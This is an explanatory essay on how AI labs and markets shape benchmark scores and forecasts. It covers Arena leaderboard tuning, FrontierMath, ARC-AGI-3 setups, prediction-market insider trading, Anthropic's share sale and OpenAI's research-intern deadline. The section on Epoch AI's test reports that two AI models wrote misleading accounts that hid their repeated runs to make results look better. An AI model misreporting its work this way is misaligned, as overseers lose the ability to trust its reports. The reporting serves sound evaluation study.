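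In practice, a lab's trial versions aren't identical. When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059. Some of that difference probably reflects voters' real preferences. If the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 11 points, and the noise has the same standard deviation, the best result will be about 31 points above the average version, and half of that lead will persist with new voters. But voters may prefer that version for its friendlier tone, so even the lasting half of its lead doesn't necessarily mean that it is more capable.

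The half of the gain that comes from luck disappears as new visitors vote, so luck matters most in the first days after a launch. That is a problem for a market that settles that week. Arena promised to label a score "provisional" if the lab had tested more than ten versions at once, and to keep the label until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release.

### Training for the leaderboard

Labs can gain more by training on the questions Arena's voters ask. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its contests on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions. The version that got 70% of its data from Arena won 49.9%, but it did little better on other tasks. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the questions visitors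 asked on the site.

LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so doubling the win rate there doesn't mean doubling it among human voters. Still, one would expect targeting to produce a large gain on one test and little elsewhere.

Arena's critics then got a public example in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 with an impressive Arena score earned by a version the public could not download. The programmer Simon Willison called the episode a scandal and Arena's statement about it a "pseudo-apology". A forecaster who had bet on Llama 4's rank could have been right about a model that nobody outside Meta could use.

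In July 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI was using contractors to improve its Grok 3 model's rank on a coding leaderboard. According to AI CERTs, the contractors allegedly used a platform belonging to the data company Scale AI to supply prompts that closely resembled WebDev Arena's tasks. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that visitors to WebDev Arena voted on websites that models had built at their request. Critics called the project "hillclimbing", or making small changes that each raise a score. LMArena's chief executive said that collecting data through contractors was a normal part of developing a model.

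Both descriptions can be correct. People who learn to build better websites for Arena's voters may also build better ones for customers, and the same may be true of Grok. But the project's reported purpose was a leaderboard rank, so it is better evidence of targeting than Meta's 27 versions, which Meta could have tested on Arena simply to find out which one people liked.

### FrontierMath

OpenAI went further and paid for a benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI first released in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it, and the best models then solved less than 2% of the problems. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%.

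The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that many of the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath did not know OpenAI was paying. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and didn't get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. In a statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

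Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it could have used the problems to choose between versions of a model. A lab that tries ten training methods and keeps the one with the best FrontierMath score has aimed at the test without training on any of its questions. One commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suspected something similar, noting that OpenAI reported 32% for a smaller model that scored 11% when Epoch AI tested it. There was also a gap for o3. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* explains that OpenAI's figure probably came from a version with more computing power than the one it released.

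Epoch AI added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, on July 11, 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent several weeks turning their own research into a question whose answer a computer could check. Epoch AI wrote that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. Fourteen months later, AI had solved each of them at least once, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report.

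| Model | Tier 4 score | Edition of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83.0% | Revised |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 87.8% or 90.2%, depending on the source | Revised |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), September 2026 | 97.6% | Revised |

Part of the jump between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a change in the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrections and 7 removals, which left 43 problems, two of them public. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private problems in the original edition. If all 18 survived the revision and the model's answers to the 12 corrected problems had also been right, it would have scored at most 30 out of 41, or 73%. The revision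 could therefore account for a large part of the jump to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not for Astra's score, which is equivalent to 40 out of 41.

OpenAI's access to the problems seems to have mattered little. It could see 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had memorized answers, they should have done better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the hidden ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved in two attempts were hidden, when chance alone would suggest three or four. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, by 52% to 42%, but Epoch AI found that none of these differences was statistically significant.

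Comparing a model's scores on visible and hidden problems can show whether it memorized the visible ones, but not whether the lab trained it on similar problems. If a lab hired mathematicians to write thousands of problems in the style of FrontierMath, its model would improve on both the visible and hidden sets. Anthropic's scores are more reassuring about OpenAI's access to the problems, since Claude Fable 5 got close to 90% without that access, though Anthropic could also have trained on similar problems.

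The best reason to think that most of the gain was real is that AI systems also solved famous open problems outside the test in the same months, and nobody could have trained them on solutions that didn't exist. Astra's solution to Tier 4's last unsolved problem also suggests that the gain was real. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that Astra's solution was close to his own, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

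### One model, two scores

Sometimes a lab raises a score by changing how the test is run. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI blamed much of the low score on the testing software in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and deleted the oldest part of a game's record when the record grew too long.

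OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's argument is reasonable, because a person who forgot all their plans after each move would play badly too. ARC Prize, which runs the test, wanted one simple setup for every company's models to compare them fairly.

When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it with both its standard setup and OpenAI's. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's, and says the leaderboard will show both scores from now on. A forecast that AI would reach 90% in 2026 would be true with OpenAI's setup and false with the standard one, so if a resolution rule names only the benchmark, the result depends on who chooses the setup.

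OpenAI advertised the higher of Astra's two scores. A table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard setup. Astra scored 62.7% with that setup, still an enormous improvement. OpenAI discloses the setup in a footnote, which also explains that the announcement's scores are the highest at any level of effort, meaning how long the model may think. The announcement also includes tests on which Astra did worse than Anthropic's models.

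### How to separate ability from practice

Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt suggested a remedy in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They distinguish training on a test's actual questions, which is cheating, from training on the type of task in the test, which isn't. Training on the type of task can still make comparisons misleading, just as a student who has taken twenty practice exams may outscore an equally able one who has taken none.

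One way to make the comparison fairer is to train every model on the same task-related data before testing it. Researchers did this with older and newer models. The newer models had initially scored higher than older ones that used similar amounts of computing power, but most of that advantage disappeared after the extra training, evidently because the newer models had already been trained on more data of this kind.

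That result concerns models from 2023 and 2024 and tests that are now easy, so we can't infer from it how much of Astra's progress came from practice. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the experiment on today's best models, because they would need to train models that labs keep private.

However, outsiders can write new questions. A model may have seen old questions or discussions of them, but it can't have memorized questions that appeared after its training ended. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and Astra scored 100% on it. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws that people found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on that version.

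Memory may not explain the whole 61-point difference, since the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also fell, from 78.5% to 5.5%. Astra's lead over Sol was larger on the new questions than on the old ones, so the improvement between the two models was real even if the perfect score exaggerated Astra's ability. Forecasts of a particular score and forecasts of general progress could need quite different corrections for labs aiming at the test.

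Unsolved problems avoid the difficulty almost entirely, because they have no answers to memorize. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* presents a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom picked them from a list of 652 for their interest and difficulty. Each model gets a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture in a form that a computer can check. Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

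The fixed list also deals with selective reporting, because readers can see how often a model failed. They couldn't if a lab tried 500 open problems and announced only the five it solved. Astra scored 3% on the list, so a forecaster who took its Tier 4 score of "97.6% on research-level mathematics" literally would badly overestimate how often the model succeeds at research. The 3% doesn't show that the Tier 4 score was fake, since the problems on the list are much harder.

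### Being measured and being forecast

None of these cases involves a forecast. A lab can gain customers, press coverage and recruits on the day it announces a high score, even if nobody predicted that score.

A forecast adds a deadline to a benchmark, and usually a threshold. Suppose a lab's model scores 88% on a benchmark in early December, and a widely followed forecast is on whether any model will reach 90% by December 31. Reaching 90% in January is nearly as good if the lab cares only about the benchmark, but if it cares about the forecast, it has a reason to use extra computing power before the deadline. In the known cases, the deadlines that mattered were the labs' own. Meta tested its 27 versions just before a launch, and OpenAI announced its best scores when it introduced new models.

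Prediction markets on which company would lead Arena had been open for months when Meta was testing, so someone at Meta could have been watching the odds. But neither Singh and colleagues nor LMArena mentions a market as a motive, and even without a market, Meta had an obvious reason to want a good ranking for a major release.

OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath problems by November 2024, before Manifold's question about scores in 2026, so the question can't have been the reason. Traders also underestimated the result. An undated copy of the question shows them giving a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more, with 60–70% as the most likely range. Astra passed that range by a wide margin more than three months before the deadline. If OpenAI had been aiming for the score traders expected, it could have stopped much sooner.

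Forecasters also tend to choose benchmarks that labs already care about, because results come out regularly and people follow them. Scores on these benchmarks would probably rise faster than scores on obscure ones even if no lab read the forecasts. To find an effect of forecasting, someone would have to compare similar benchmarks with and without prediction markets.

A lab's own instructions would be more direct evidence. The reporting on xAI described contractors whose work was meant to improve a model's rank on a named leaderboard. Nobody has published a similar account of a lab trying to beat the odds on Polymarket or a forecast date on Metaculus.

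## Whether market prices change what labs do

OpenAI is very unlikely to have been trying to move the odds on FrontierMath, but people who can influence AI development sometimes gain or lose money when a market price changes. A lab employee can bet on a launch date, and a lab selling shares raises more money if investors expect more of AI.

George Soros's theory of reflexivity is about prices that alter what they measure. In *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, Soros (2014) starts from the idea that people think both to understand the world and to change it to their advantage. Whether it is raining doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but if you tell someone "I love you", their reaction may change how you feel, and so whether what you said is true.

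A share price is supposed to reflect what a company will earn. Soros points out that the price can also change those earnings, for instance when a company sells new shares for more than they are worth. If a company has $1,000 of assets and 100 shares, each share is worth $10. If overexcited investors then pay $20 each for 100 new shares, the company has $3,000 and 200 shares, each worth $15. The investors' mistake has made the original shares 50% more valuable and given the company $2,000 to spend on whatever excited them.

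In Soros's account, a boom needs a real trend and a misconception about it that strengthen each other. In a property boom, easy credit pushes up house prices, and lenders take the higher prices as proof that lending is safe, forgetting that the prices depend on their own loans. Booms build slowly, then collapse fast because people who borrowed have to sell.

He says economists largely ignored the theory until the 2008 financial crisis. It is hard to test because it allows for feedback that either corrects mistakes or enlarges them, and almost any price history fits one or the other. But it suggests checking whether a price gives the people who could bring an AI milestone forward more money or a stronger reason to do so.

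### Six million dollars on the best model

Polymarket ran a market on which company would have the best AI model at the end of 2025. Its rule was nearly the same as the 2026 market's, so the Google contract paid out if a Google model led Arena's text leaderboard at noon on December 31. According to Struct, a site that displays trading records, 12,396 traders made 97,027 transactions worth about $6 million in the Google contract.

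That comes to about $480 per trader. The $6 million total also overstates how much people disagreed, because the last trades were at 99.9 cents, when traders who were almost certain to receive a dollar gave up a tenth of a cent per contract to get their cash early. One of them sold about 7,600 contracts, which added $7,600 to the volume, although the buyers could gain only $7.60.

The $6 million is also small for the industry. Parisi (2026), in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*, puts trading on Kalshi and Polymarket at tens of billions of dollars a month. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. At that rate, the company takes in $6 million about every 40 minutes. It wouldn't rearrange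 a launch to win that much, though the money might tempt an employee.

### Leaks from inside the companies

Some employees seem to have bet on inside information. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new large language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 in total, The Information reported. The accounts' owners are anonymous, and may have worked at OpenAI or guessed well.

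OpenAI has since fired an employee who, one of its executives said, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". The company didn't reveal the employee's name or trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which reproduces a report by WIRED. WIRED also described an analysis in which Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. In November 2023, two days after Sam Altman lost his job at OpenAI, another new account bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never placed another bet.

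Unusual Whales looked at how new the accounts were, what they had traded before and how much they bet. Those are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a search through thousands of accounts for big winning bets will also turn up some lucky people. The 13 accounts could belong to one person.

In the most serious known case, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering in May 2026. They allege that he looked at confidential company data and then risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October 15 and December 4, 2025, making a profit of about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). He bet on search trends, not AI (Grantham-Philips, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*, 2026). Google put him on leave and called such bets "a serious breach of our policies" (OPB,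 *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, 2026).

If the suspicions are right, the bettors in all these cases used leaked information about what a company was about to do or publish. To have moved a release, a bettor would have had to act before the company fixed the date, or have had some way to change it. The reports and charges contain no allegation that anyone changed a release date to win a bet. A web browser takes months to prepare, so people who bet 40 hours before its launch were almost certainly too late to influence the date.

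Leaks make forecasts follow labs more closely. During the four days when Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was private, an insider with a trading account could have moved a market price most of the way to the correct value in an afternoon. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, once praised his site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

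Companies and exchanges now discourage insider betting. OpenAI and Google forbid employees to bet on confidential information, and Apple restricted its staff's use of prediction markets in a November filing, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). Polymarket and Kalshi ban insider trading in their US rulebooks, but enforcement is up to a federal regulator, and the current administration has discouraged it, according to Nusca's *Prediction markets and the insider trading problem* (2026). If employees obey the rules, prices just before a launch will be less accurate. The rules should also stop most bettors who could change a launch date, because anyone who plans to delay a launch knows something that other traders don't.

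### Betting on a deadline you can move

Economists call it *outcome manipulation* when traders change an event to win their bets on it. Ottaviani and Sørensen gave what they believed was the first formal analysis of it in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2007). At the time, Google, Yahoo and Hewlett-Packard were promoting prediction markets as a way for companies to find out what their employees knew.

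In the model, employees bet on whether a project will finish by a deadline. They have different opinions and different private information. Each can also help or hinder the project, at a cost that rises more and more steeply. Their efforts add up on a scale of log-odds, which for a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

new log-odds = log-odds from opinions and evidence + the sum of everyone's pushes

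On this scale a push of 0.5 raises a 50% chance to 62%, but it raises a 90% chance only to 94%.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that every trader pushes for the outcome they bet on. The two sides' efforts partly offset each other, which wastes work, but usually some net effect remains. With two equally cautious traders, that net effect moves the chance of success toward 50%. When the price is below 50 cents, the optimist's own estimate is closer to 50% than the pessimist's, so a push changes it more, and the optimist pushes harder. Above 50 cents, the pessimist does. The net effect never moves the price past 50 cents.

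The model treats helping and hindering as equally easy, which seems wrong for AI labs. One engineer can't finish an AI model a month early, but one reviewer might hold it up for a week by asking for another safety test. If employees did manipulate their labs' deadlines, they would probably cause more delays than early launches.

Suppose an employee holds 20,000 contracts that each pay $1 if her lab releases a model this month. If she can raise the chance from 0.4 to 0.7, perhaps by rushing a review, her expected payout rises from $8,000 to $14,000. The $6,000 gain might tempt her, but if getting caught would cost her $500,000 in pay, the gamble is a bad one whenever the chance of getting caught is above 1.2%. Her lab has even less reason to care about $6,000, since Anthropic takes in that much in under three seconds.

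Bigger bets would be more tempting. The $2.75 million that the Google engineer allegedly risked would buy almost 6.9 million contracts at 40 cents, and raising the chance to 0.7 would then be worth about $2.1 million. But nobody could buy that many contracts quietly in a market with only $6 million in total trading, because the price would rise sharply before they finished.

Ottaviani and Sørensen left it to others to measure how much outcome manipulation happens. The known cases at AI companies don't help measure this, because they concern information rather than efforts to change an outcome.

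### The chief executive who read out a list

One chief executive did change an outcome that people were betting on. On October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, ended the company's quarterly earnings call with the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) explains that users of Kalshi and Polymarket had bet on which words people would say during the call, in a market worth $84,000.

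Armstrong had no business reason to end with a list of words, so the market almost certainly changed what he said. He didn't need a bet of his own to motivate him, because reading the list took a few seconds and didn't affect Coinbase's products.

Some decisions at AI labs are almost as easy to change. A manager with a finished model can choose whether to release it on the 31st or the 1st, call it GPT-6 or something more modest, and put it on Arena before noon or later. Markets often settle on these details, so a manager who had seen the odds could easily shift a date by a day for fun or publicity. But giving a model a new ability takes many people months of work, and an $84,000 market is too small to pay for that or make up for abandoning other plans.

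### From a share price to a data center

If investors expect AI to earn a lot, they pay more for a lab's shares and lend to its suppliers at lower interest rates. The lab can then use more chips to train better models, which may lead investors to expect even higher earnings. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026, the first by a major AI lab, provides figures for several of these steps.

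Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of that range. Investors wanted several times that many shares, so it sold 980 million at $83 and raised $81.31 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock market debut. It was also raising $26 billion privately at the same price. Investor demand increased the proceeds of the share sale by about $20 billion over the original plan. By comparison, the company had spent about $14 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2026, AsiaOne reports.

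However, the extra money may not have sped anything up. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus for the share sale, reports that Anthropic had already raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. A company with that much unspent cash is probably shorter of chips, electricity and finished buildings than of money. Anthropic's customers also paid it almost $17 billion in the third quarter alone.

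But Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing from suppliers including Amazon and Google. That is more than eleven years of revenue at the October rate, so the company could hardly have signed the contracts unless it expected to grow enormously or raise much more from investors. The buyers of its shares were also betting on growth, since the offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, more than 18 times its annual revenue.

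In this sense, forecasts clearly affect how much computing power a lab orders. But these are sales forecasts, which Anthropic and its investors could base on the company's recent growth. It had 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year in September 2026, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. Nothing in the reporting on the sale suggests that buyers consulted Metaculus's forecast of when general AI will arrive.

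The prospectus does contain something closer to a milestone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic will find it harder to drop the plan now that it has told investors about it, much as the researchers van Lente and Rip described had to deliver what they had promised to funders. But the company presumably had the plan before it wrote the prospectus, so the share sale may only have strengthened an existing commitment.

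Some investors care more about which lab is ahead than about dates. Peter Singlehurst, an investor quoted by AsiaOne, expects that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". An investor who believes this will want a lab to stay ahead whether general AI is expected in 2027 or 2035. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund is a better example of a dated forecast attracting capital, but when a fund buys shares from other investors, the companies receive no new money.

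The strength of the loop depends on how much of an initial rise in investors' expectations comes back after one trip around it. Suppose expectations rise by 10%, which raises funding by 5%, computing power by 4% and capability by 1%, and investors respond by raising their expectations another 1%. If each trip adds a tenth of the previous rise, the total comes to about 11.1%, so the loop has added little. But if investors overreact to a 1% gain in capability and raise their expectations another 10%, expectations can keep rising until something outside the loop stops them. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

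The effect of computing power on capability is particularly hard to measure. Anthropic spent nearly four times as much on computing in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, while its pace of progress roughly doubled. METR credited most of that speedup to help from AI, but that AI also uses computing power and was the product of earlier spending.

### When AI improved and shares fell

Impressive AI does not reliably raise share prices. Technology shares fell in the autumn of 2026, when AI was solving famous mathematical problems. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

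AsiaOne attributes the fall to high valuations, the rising cost of AI infrastructure and the sudden resignation of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. None of these is about whether AI is getting better. Someone who believes in the loop could reply that prices already reflected the progress investors expected. Prices can't have reflected the Riemann proof, which surprised forecasters, but labs can't sell a proof, so investors may not have cared about it.

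Anthropic's own shares also fit the simple loop poorly. They opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed that day at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Alpöge announced the proof the next day. By the last close before November 30, the shares had slipped to $91.88, about 5% below their first-day close. They then jumped to $106.45 on the day Anthropic announced its training delay, according to ABC News.

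Less than a week before that jump, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) warned that investors in data centers, chips and cloud computing were counting on new models to arrive on schedule, and that any meaningful delay would upset them. It offered no evidence from prices, and Anthropic's shareholders evidently weren't upset. But postponing the start of training alarms investors less than holding back a finished product. Other news may also have contributed to the jump, since President Trump was trying to get Huang reinstated at Nvidia around the same time.

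The dates of the Riemann proof are only modest evidence that share prices don't determine when labs announce milestones. Alpöge finished the proof on November 16, Anthropic set its share price on the 18th, and he announced the proof on the 20th. Each extra dollar on the share price would have brought the company $980 million, more than 160 times the volume of Polymarket's Google contract. If its managers thought the proof would impress investors, they had a strong incentive to publish it on the 17th, but they didn't. However, Alpöge may have needed those days to check the proof, and lawyers usually advise companies to avoid publicity during a share sale.

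Money from investors can also help a lab afford to be cautious. In October, Mowshowitz took Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, with $81 billion more from the sale, Anthropic unilaterally postponed training for six weeks. The sale may not have caused the change, but it made the delay easier to afford.

A long fall in share prices could still slow labs down, even if they ignored it. Share prices influence investment partly because managers learn from them. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a model by Itay Goldstein and Alexander Guembel in which a trader drives down a company's share price by betting against it. The managers take the low price as bad news about a project and invest less, which lowers the company's value and lets the trader profit.

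AI labs are also exposed to market prices through their suppliers. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and their investors can count Anthropic's promised spending as future sales. Anthropic's ability to keep those promises depends partly on investors staying enthusiastic about AI. Investors who forget this make a mistake like the one Soros describes in property booms, when lenders forget that house prices depend on their own loans.

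Some of Anthropic's other suppliers borrow to buy chips and build data centers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if loans become scarce or expensive, computing power it has ordered may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". It lists this as a risk, not as something that has happened. If that happened, a model that needed the computing power would be late, and investors who had sold AI shares because they expected slower progress would have helped cause the delay. The effect would take time to appear, because a data center due to open next spring already has most of its funding, while one planned for 2029 may not.

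## Whether announcing a date brings a milestone forward

Suppliers and investors can also plan around dates that a lab sets for itself. In a livestream in late October 2025, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company aimed to have an AI system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Altman called these internal goals. He said OpenAI might completely fail to meet them, but that the public ought to know about them because so much was at stake.

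OpenAI later announced that it had met the first goal on time. No other AI lab has such a full public record of setting a dated target and reporting the result, but most of that record comes from OpenAI itself.

### OpenAI grades its own intern

The title of MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) suggests that the project had become central to OpenAI's research by March 2026. Pachocki told the magazine that an automated intern would be a system you could give tasks that would take a person a few days.

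OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on September 6 that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Pachocki's description in March didn't include the words "well-defined" or "under human direction", and both make the goal easier to meet. Altman had also spoken of an intern running on hundreds of thousands of AI chips, which the September definition doesn't mention. These may be differences of wording rather than a retreat, since nobody had published a precise test in 2025, but OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged whether it had succeeded.

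OpenAI's most quoted figure is that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, took the figure to mean more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they produced. An agent that spends eight hours on a bug adds one agent-workday whether or not it fixes the bug. OpenAI warned that research as a whole probably wouldn't speed up as much as these measures increased.

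Success rates are more informative. In November, OpenAI estimated that its agents finished 46% of researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. So a month after the deadline, agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a day, while the goal was for them to handle tasks that take a few days. These results are still compatible with OpenAI's definition, which allows an intern "under human direction" to get help. In the six months before the September announcement, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help.

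These rates also depend on who decides what counts as success. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes for its September figures, which exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over the year, researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement could come from choosing tasks that suit the agents.

The rates rose steadily, so OpenAI had a lot of freedom over when to announce success. Suppose it had defined an intern as a system that finishes a certain share of two-to-four-hour tasks alone. That share rose by about 3.3 percentage points a month between March and October, so lowering the pass mark from 45% to 35% would have brought the milestone forward by about three months with no change in the models.

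### Tests by people outside OpenAI

Epoch AI ran a harder test in October. It asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train an AI model after pretraining (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run AI) and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method.

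On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. But its method made training slower. When the researchers compared results after similar running times and excluded gains from repeating runs until one happened to do well, Sol's share fell to 15%. Fable 5's share was 2%, according to the full report (Owen, 2026).

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own repeated runs at all. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, scored higher but still didn't match it.

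Epoch AI's test doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because it required a model to come up with an idea, try it and judge the results alone, which is closer to OpenAI's goal for 2028 than to its goal for 2026. The finding that counts most against the 2026 goal is the model's misleading write-ups, because a supervisor saves much less time if they have to recheck everything an intern reports.

In December, Scale AI published a broader test. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks in AI research and development, each with a working starting point and a best possible score. Models are scored on how much of the gap between the two they close, so a model that raises accuracy from 11% to 74%, where 100% is perfect, has closed 71% of the gap. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and that no model averaged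 more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. Perfect scores may be impossible for anyone, so 29.7% doesn't mean that Astra is 30% as good as a human researcher.

METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a job that a supervisor might well give an intern. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, but they rated the newest models as borderline acceptable and models from a year earlier as clearly below standard, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Together, the tests suggest that OpenAI had useful assistants by its deadline, and that a stricter judge might have failed them.

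### What publication added

OpenAI wanted an automated researcher long before the livestream. The Information described it the next day as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI, and as one reason OpenAI had worked so hard on its models' programming skills. Nobody has published evidence that the announcement brought the intern forward. Such evidence would have to show that, before October 2025, OpenAI's internal plan had a later date, or that the company would have missed September 2026 if it had kept the date private.

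A public deadline can motivate people because missing it is embarrassing. But Altman had softened the embarrassment by saying that OpenAI might fail, and the company could also avoid it by choosing an easier definition of the milestone. A deadline pressures managers to either do that or improve the system, and changing the definition takes less work. OpenAI paused some of its training for safety reasons that summer and still announced success in the first week of September, so either the research plan had slack or the definition was loose.

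The announcement may have been more useful for raising money. In the same presentation, Altman said OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, with roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. Investors who have to help pay for that will want to know what it is for, and an automated researcher by a certain month is easier to sell than a vague promise of AGI. When asked when AGI would arrive, Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and gave the March 2028 goal instead, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. OpenAI later used the 3.1 figure in a post about what businesses could do with its products.

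If the money bought chips sooner, the announcement could have sped up research. The effect would probably be small for the intern, which was due only eleven months after the announcement, because large data centers take longer than that to plan and build. It could be larger for the 2028 goal.

Anthropic offers a rough comparison because it had no well-known deadline for a research intern. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Research therefore changed quickly even without a well-known deadline, presumably because AI agents had become much better at programming. But Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things, and Claude produced some of the ratings behind Anthropic's figure.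 Anthropic's managers could also read OpenAI's dates, so those dates may have influenced Anthropic as well.

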